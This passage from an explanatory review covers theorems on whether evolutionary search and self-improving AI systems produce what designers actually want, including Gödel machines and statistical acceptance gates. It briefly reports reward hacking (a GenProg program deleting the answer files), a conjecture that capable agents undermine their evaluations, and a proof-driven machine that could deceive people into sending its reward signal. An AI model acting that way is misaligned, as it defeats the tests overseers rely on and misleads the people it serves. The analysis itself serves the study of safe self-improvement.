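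The theorem compares the result with the best possible one, not with the starting point, so the goal as a whole can improve even when distortion is inevitable. An agent that splits 50 units of effort evenly between the measured and unmeasured qualities achieves a total of 10. If it doubles its effort but puts most of it into the measured quality, the total still rises to 10.9, although the unmeasured quality drops from 5 to 1.

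Wang and Huang also argue that tools make the problem worse, because each pair of tools can interact in a way that needs its own test. If every pair interacts, ten tools create 55 qualities to check and a hundred create 5,050. Five tests per tool would cover 91% of those qualities with ten tools and 10% with a hundred.

They argue that one overall score could not cover everything, because a single number controls only one quality. That goes too far, since the designers' goal in their own model is a single number. The total from one of Muir's cages was also a single number, yet it included the harm that hens did to one another. A score needs to respond to each quality in the right proportion, however many numbers it contains. They also conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will start to undermine the evaluation itself.

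### How much would designers have to specify?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about the designers' wishes a fixed objective must contain to be safe for a very capable agent. They consider objectives that reward outcomes, however the agent brings them about. By catastrophe they mean a result below a safety threshold, which is itself no higher than what an agent that knows nothing would achieve. Their lower bound is:

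bits of information ≥ D/p

Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the result of pursuing an arbitrary objective. The reason for dividing by p is that if the agent probably can't reach a given safe outcome, the objective has to identify many alternatives.

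On a scale where the best result is 1, suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary objective yields about 0.01. D is then about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that millions or billions of outcomes might be necessary. But nobody has measured D or p for a real system.

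The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, but people's preferences have patterns. A second version sorts outcomes into groups, and all the outcomes in a group have the same value. The agent must end up in one of the groups, so if there are 1,000 of them, p for the easiest group is at least one in 1,000, and the bound in this example can't exceed about 2,300 bits. Marklund and colleagues reply that grouping may help little if similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable. Whether fixed objectives are hopeless therefore depends on how far an agent can generalize from what people tell it.

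Their last theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. However few bits the designers can communicate, some objective and some limited amount of optimization will do better than none, as long as some of the best uninformed policies are really better than others. The five variants behave the same way, with the largest gain when the designer keeps the top three. The theorem guarantees that a suitable objective and amount exist, but the designer can't find them from the score alone. In the table of repeated rounds, the score rose just as steadily after the goal had begun to fall.

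## Can a match between evolved improvement and the designers' goals be proved?

A designer who can state exactly what she wants still needs to know whether evolution can produce it, how long that will take, and whether each apparent improvement is real. Researchers have proved theorems about all three questions, but nearly all of these theorems assume that the score used for selection already measures what she wants.

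### Which behaviours can evolve

Valiant (2009) asked in *Evolvability* which complex mechanisms natural selection can produce without extraordinary luck. For example, a cell may need to make a certain protein in some situations and not in others. The cell can detect n conditions, each present or absent. Valiant assumes that an ideal function gives the best response to every combination of conditions. The cell's performance is the share of situations in which it responds ideally minus the share in which it does not, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

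Each generation has a limited number of mutants, each of which meets a limited number of situations. If any mutants perform clearly better than their parent, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, either the parent or a mutant that performs about as well survives. Valiant calls a class of ideal functions evolvable if some scheme of mutation and selection can, with high probability, get as close as required to any function in the class from any starting point. The numbers of generations, mutants and situations may grow only polynomially with n and the required accuracy.

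He proved that rules of the form "respond only if all of these conditions are present" are evolvable when every combination of conditions is equally common. Suppose the ideal is to respond only when conditions 1 and 4 are both present:

| The cell responds when | Performance |
| --- | --- |
| condition 2 is present | 0 |
| condition 1 is present | 0.5 |
| conditions 1 and 4 are present | 1 |

Mutations can add, remove or swap one condition, so a single mutation leads from each row to the next, and each step improves performance.

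Parity functions are not evolvable in the same circumstances. The ideal is to respond when an odd number of the conditions in some set are present. If the set is 1, 3 and 4, a cell that applies this rule to conditions 1 and 3 is right exactly half the time, and so is a cell that applies it to 2 and 5. Both have a performance of 0, so selection can't favour the one that is nearly correct. With 50 conditions there are more than 10¹⁵ possible sets. Valiant showed that either the population or the number of generations would have to grow exponentially with the number of conditions.

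A learner that could study individual situations would avoid this problem. It could treat each situation and its correct response as an equation, and work out the set from little more than 50 equations. Selection responds only to total performance, so it can't use the information in individual situations.

*Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) explains that the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman showed a class of functions to be evolvable if and only if it can be learned through correlational queries. In this kind of learning, the learner proposes a function and receives only an approximate measure of how well it agrees with the ideal one, without ever seeing an example.

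It is easy to prove that a learner can imitate evolution, because it can query the performance of each mutant. To prove that evolution can imitate a learner, Feldman designed organisms whose mutations carry out the learner's program. A small part of the organism's behaviour stores the answers to the learner's earlier queries, and selection between mutants supplies the next answer. Real mutations are unlikely to be so well organized, so the equivalence shows what selection could achieve with the best possible scheme of mutation, which may be far more than a designer's own scheme can achieve.

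What evolution can learn also depends on the performance measure. According to *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (2010), some measures make evolution as powerful as a learner that can use a wider range of statistical queries. Even those queries are not enough to learn parity functions.

In *Evolution with Drifting Targets*, Kanade, Valiant and Vaughan (2010) allowed the ideal function to change over time. Suppose every cell not yet close to the ideal has at least one possible mutant that performs at least 0.01 better. Their theorem then guarantees that selection can get close within 1,600 generations. It also guarantees that the population will very probably be close at any later time, provided the ideal response changes in no more than one situation in 1,600 per generation. They also proved that every evolvable class has some scheme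 that can keep up with a slow enough change.

A polynomial bound can still be large. With 50 conditions, 2,500 possible mutants and a 5% allowance for error, the theorem's formula gives about 24 million test situations per generation. Fewer may be enough in practice, but *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025) notes that few experiments have tested whether classes that are evolvable in theory also evolve in simulations.

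The theory also measures performance in the situations that the organism will meet. Suppose that in a designer's tests, condition 4 is always present when condition 1 is. A cell that responds to condition 1 alone performs perfectly in those tests. If the two conditions vary independently in use, its performance drops to 0.5, much like a robot that still follows the lamp after someone has moved the lamp away from the exit.

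### How long a search will take

A running-time theorem limits how many candidates an evolutionary algorithm will test, on average, before it finds the best one. The thresholds at which copying errors outpace selection come from theorems of this kind. Corus, Dang and colleagues (2014), in *Level-Based Analysis of Genetic Algorithms and Other Search Processes*, proved one that covers many algorithms at once, including those that recombine candidates. To use it, a designer divides all possible candidates into levels, with the target at the top, and checks three conditions:

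1. Once a fixed share of the population has reached a level, every new candidate has at least some minimum chance of reaching a higher one.
2. Once some candidates are on the higher level, their expected share grows by a factor of at least 1 + δ per generation, until it reaches the fixed share.
3. The population is large enough that chance rarely eliminates them.

In a simple example, the candidates are whole numbers from 1 to n, and the target is n. The program picks each parent at random from the best half of the population. It then adds 1 to the parent, subtracts a fixed amount or leaves it unchanged, each with a probability of one third. If 10% of the population has reached the next level, those candidates make up 20% of the best half. Two thirds of their offspring stay on that level or go higher, so the expected share in the next generation is at least 13%, and δ is 1/3. If only half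 did, the share might not grow, and the theorem would give no guarantee.

For n = 1,000, a population of 1,146 is large enough, and the formula gives an upper limit of about 236 million candidates, or 206,000 generations. This limit is very cautious, since a population that starts with all 1s might need little more than the minimum of 999 generations. *Multiplicative Up-Drift* (2019) sharpened the theorem so that the limit grows in proportion to 1/δ instead of 1/δ². With a δ of 0.01, that factor falls from 10,000 to 100.

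These levels don't have to follow the score. A designer could define them by her own goal, and if the three conditions held, she would have a proof that selecting on the score produces what she wants. But the conditions have to hold for every possible population. In the five-variant example, the second condition fails once only the variants that score 4 and 5 remain, because selection then reduces the share of the one that serves the goal better. To rule out such cases, she would need to know the goal value of everything the search might produce. The theorem also covers only the time until the best candidate first appears, and if the score doesn't identify that candidate, she won't know to keep it.

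Changing environments also complicate running times. *The (1 + 1)-EA in Dynamic Environments* (2026) analyses a program with one parent and one offspring. Below a certain mutation rate, the time to reach the optimum grows only slightly faster than the size of the problem, but in another case it grows exponentially.

Language models can now design algorithms and prove limits on how long those algorithms take to run. In *Agentic Algorithm Design*, Lehre (2026) had models propose a search algorithm and then write a proof for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Of 15 runs with leading models, 12 produced an algorithm with a checked limit on its expected running time. On one problem, the new algorithm's running time grows at most with the square of the problem's size, while a standard evolutionary algorithm takes exponential time. Lehre never compared the algorithms by running them,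 so there was no test score for a model to exploit.

A proved property can still differ from the one the designers want. Running time in this theory counts only how often the algorithm looks up a candidate's score, not any other computation. In principle, an algorithm could therefore have a checked proof of speed and still be too slow to use. Only 9 of the 12 completed runs gave a polynomial limit without relying on uncounted computation. The proof also doesn't show that anyone should want the score maximized, because the score is part of the problem's definition.

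### A machine that proves its improvements

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that changes itself only when it can prove that the change is worthwhile. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof-searching program and a set of axioms, which are statements assumed to be true. The axioms describe its hardware, its initial code and whatever its designers know about the environment. They also define its utility, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life.

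The machine rewrites its code as soon as it has proved that doing so now gives more utility than leaving the code alone, which includes continuing to search for something better. If a rewrite would raise expected utility by 5, but further search would raise it by 8 after allowing for the time spent, the required theorem is false and the machine keeps searching. Schmidhuber could therefore prove that every rewrite is the best available, given the axioms and the initial proof-search method, whereas an evolving population on a local peak has no such guarantee.

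The proofs can be hard to find. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements have no proof from any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, so the machine may have to ignore some real improvements. A more practical problem is that the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. If each step offers ten choices, there are 10²⁰ possible proofs of 20 steps, and a computer that checks a billion per second would need about 3,000 years to try them all. Schmidhuber's machine instead tries short programs that generate proofs, so it finds long but regular proofs much faster. But a useful change to a complicated program may have no short or regular proof.

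For systems that learn, the designers would also need an accurate model to reason from. To prove that a new instruction makes a coding agent better, they would need axioms for deriving how a language model with billions of adjustable numbers will respond to the instruction, and which tasks users will bring. Nobody has such axioms, so the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on tests.

Even a perfect proof searcher would take the utility as given, because a proof shows only what follows from the axioms. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, an axiom adds 3 to the total reward whenever a certain signal arrives from outside. If people send the signal when they are satisfied, the machine could raise its utility either by satisfying them or by deceiving them into sending it, and the proof would be equally valid in both cases.

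The design does, however, protect the utility from accidental change. The machine evaluates every rewrite by its present utility, so it can replace that utility only after proving that the replacement would lead to a better result by the present measure. If the axioms about the hardware and the code are correct, the machine's descendants can't lose the original aim through copying errors.

### Accepting changes by statistical test

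Designers who can't prove that a change is an improvement can test it on a sample and accept a small risk of error. The trouble is that evolution produces many candidates. Suppose a safety test wrongly passes an unsafe candidate 5% of the time. If a designer tests 100 unsafe candidates and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

On average five pass. If she keeps testing until one does, she will need only about 20 attempts.

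The simplest correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With a limit of 0.05% for each of the 100 candidates, the chance that any unsafe one passes is 4.9%. Making the limit 100 times stricter less than doubles the number of comparisons needed. Under one standard formula, a 90% chance of detecting a true gain of five percentage points requires about 8,400 paired comparisons at an error rate of 5%, and about 14,600 at 0.05%. Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of comparisons.

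A designer often doesn't know how many candidates she will test. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) divides a fixed error budget among an unlimited number of tests. If the budget is 5%, the first test may have an error rate of 2.5%, the second 0.83%, the third 0.42%, and so on, so the sum never exceeds 5%. The probability of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is then at most 5%, however long the process runs. In 2015, Philip Thomas and colleagues had already developed statistical guarantees for repeated improvements to an agent's rule for choosing actions.

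The guarantee holds only if the designer chooses the candidate, the score and the error rate before she sees the test results, and if those results are a fair sample of the performance she cares about. She must also install the same version she tested. No candidate may alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of the error budget. One of GenProg's programs broke this last rule by deleting the files of correct answers.

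Wu and colleagues tried the method on a program that approximates areas under curves and can change how finely it divides each curve. A quick check on eight tasks accepted at least one change that was not an improvement in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The statistical gate accepted none, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the gate needed about nine times as many evaluations. Testing each change at a constant 5% level also let none through and needed fewer evaluations than the gate. When the program had to meet a stricter accuracy standard, even the quick check made no errors. In another set of simulations, the error budget prevented mistakes that testing at a constant 5% had let through. Nearly all of those mistakes were changes that had no effect, though, and the stricter gate rejected enough real improvements to leave performance lower.

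Lowering the allowed error rate with each test also makes later improvements harder to accept. In one simulated case, a real improvement had a 29% chance of passing when the allowed error rate was 5%. With the same maximum sample size, its chance fell below 5% at the error rate allowed for the tenth test. If each test can provide only limited evidence, the system will almost certainly accept only a finite number of changes, even if it runs forever.

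### Why test data wear out

The calculation with 100 candidates assumes that unsafe ones pass only by luck. But when a system builds new candidates from feedback on earlier ones and reuses the same test questions, it gradually adapts to those questions. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, for example, gained more on the 50 tasks used to choose them than on the full set. Correcting for the number of tests doesn't remove this bias.

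Testing on fresh data can show whether a change is a real improvement. Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier and then tested changes to it on newly drawn images. They accepted the first change, which improved accuracy by 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 draws. They rejected the second because it showed no gain on the new draws, although it had looked 0.43 points better during development.

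Fresh questions may be scarce, however. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, let a system reuse questions but require better results on those it may have seen before. They measure evidence as the money held by a gambler who starts with 1 and bets, on each question, that the candidate will do better than a set standard. If the candidate is no better than this standard, the bets have no expected profit, so the chance of the total ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. For an error rate of 5%, the system accepts the candidate when the total reaches 20. It can check the total after every question and stop early, which would make an ordinary test unreliable.

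Reusing test questions raises the standard for proof. Suppose a designer will tolerate a loss of up to 2 percentage points. If earlier tests have already used half of the available questions, a correction for reuse might require a gain of 1 point instead. The proof holds only if the real bias from reuse is no larger than the correction allows, and the designer usually has to choose the correction without knowing that bias.

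Another difference is that Gao and colleagues' theorem limits the expected share of bad updates among those accepted, rather than the chance of ever accepting one. This lets the system accept more improvements, but one disastrous update among many good ones would still meet the limit.

They compared their method with a greedy gate, which accepts any update that scores higher on the test questions. On average across three sets of tasks and two language models, 45.59% of the updates accepted by the greedy gate failed to improve the agent, compared with 2.78% for their method. Their method also produced agents with higher final scores than the other statistical methods in the comparison.

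Small tolerated losses can add up. If the limit is 1 percentage point, 20 accepted updates that each lose 0.9 points lower performance by 18 points, even though none exceeds the limit. Wu and colleagues note that researchers have studied this problem, called "bio-creep", in medical software that changes after approval. Gao and colleagues' agents showed little sign of it. The agents' largest fall from an earlier peak averaged 0.047 percentage points, compared with 4.963 under the greedy gate.

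### What a full guarantee would require

A statistical gate can show that a score has really risen, but proving that the improvement matches the designers' goal requires four more conditions. The designers need a correct formal statement of the goal and a limit on how far the measure can differ from it for any candidate the search could reach. Copies must inherit the properties the designers tested, and the test environment must represent the conditions of use.

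A simple inequality combines them. Suppose that for every reachable candidate, the measure differs from its goal value in the test environment by at most g, and its goal value differs between test and use by at most e. Copying lowers the goal value by at most h. Then:

gain in the goal ≥ measured gain − 2g − 2e − h

The formula doubles g and e because the original may be better than it looked and the new version may be worse. If the measured gain is 20 points and g, e and h are 3, 2 and 1, the goal has risen by at least 20 − 6 − 4 − 1 = 9 points. The allowances don't grow with the number of generations, since the formula compares only the first version with the last.

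The limit g has to hold for every reachable candidate because selection tends to find the exceptions. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation, the top recommender's score exceeded its real value by more than 60,000. A g large enough to cover that gap makes the guarantee useless, however well score and value correlate overall.

Each condition holds somewhere:

| Condition | Where it can hold | Where it is still missing |
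| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct formal goal | Winning at Go, proving a stated theorem | Animal welfare, honesty, usefulness |
| Limited gap between measure and goal | A proof checker that scores proofs of the desired theorem | Scores based on samples, approval or partial records |
| Faithful inheritance | Exact copies of a program | Bred animals, AI models that continue training after the test |
| Representative test environment | Random draws from a fixed set of images, if only that set matters | New users, new tasks, competitors that adapt |

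The search for a machine-checked proof comes closest to meeting all four. The theorem is the goal, the checker's verdict is the measure, a proof can be copied exactly, and a valid proof holds wherever anyone uses it. Someone still has to state the right theorem, and Lehre's running times, which leave out some of the computation, show that this is not guaranteed.

Breeding offers a weaker guarantee. Under Griffing's assumptions, selecting on group totals can't lower the next generation's expected output, but the guarantee covers only output.

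For AI agents in general use, no published proof appears to cover all four conditions. The proofs for the statistical gates concern a declared score, and Wu and colleagues state that their method can't repair a badly specified objective. They also describe SEA, a framework for self-improving agents released in July 2026, which combines similar tests and a fixed error budget with a broader design. SEA's individual statistical tools rest on established theory, but the whole system's changes alter the data it will receive next, and its safety remains unproved.
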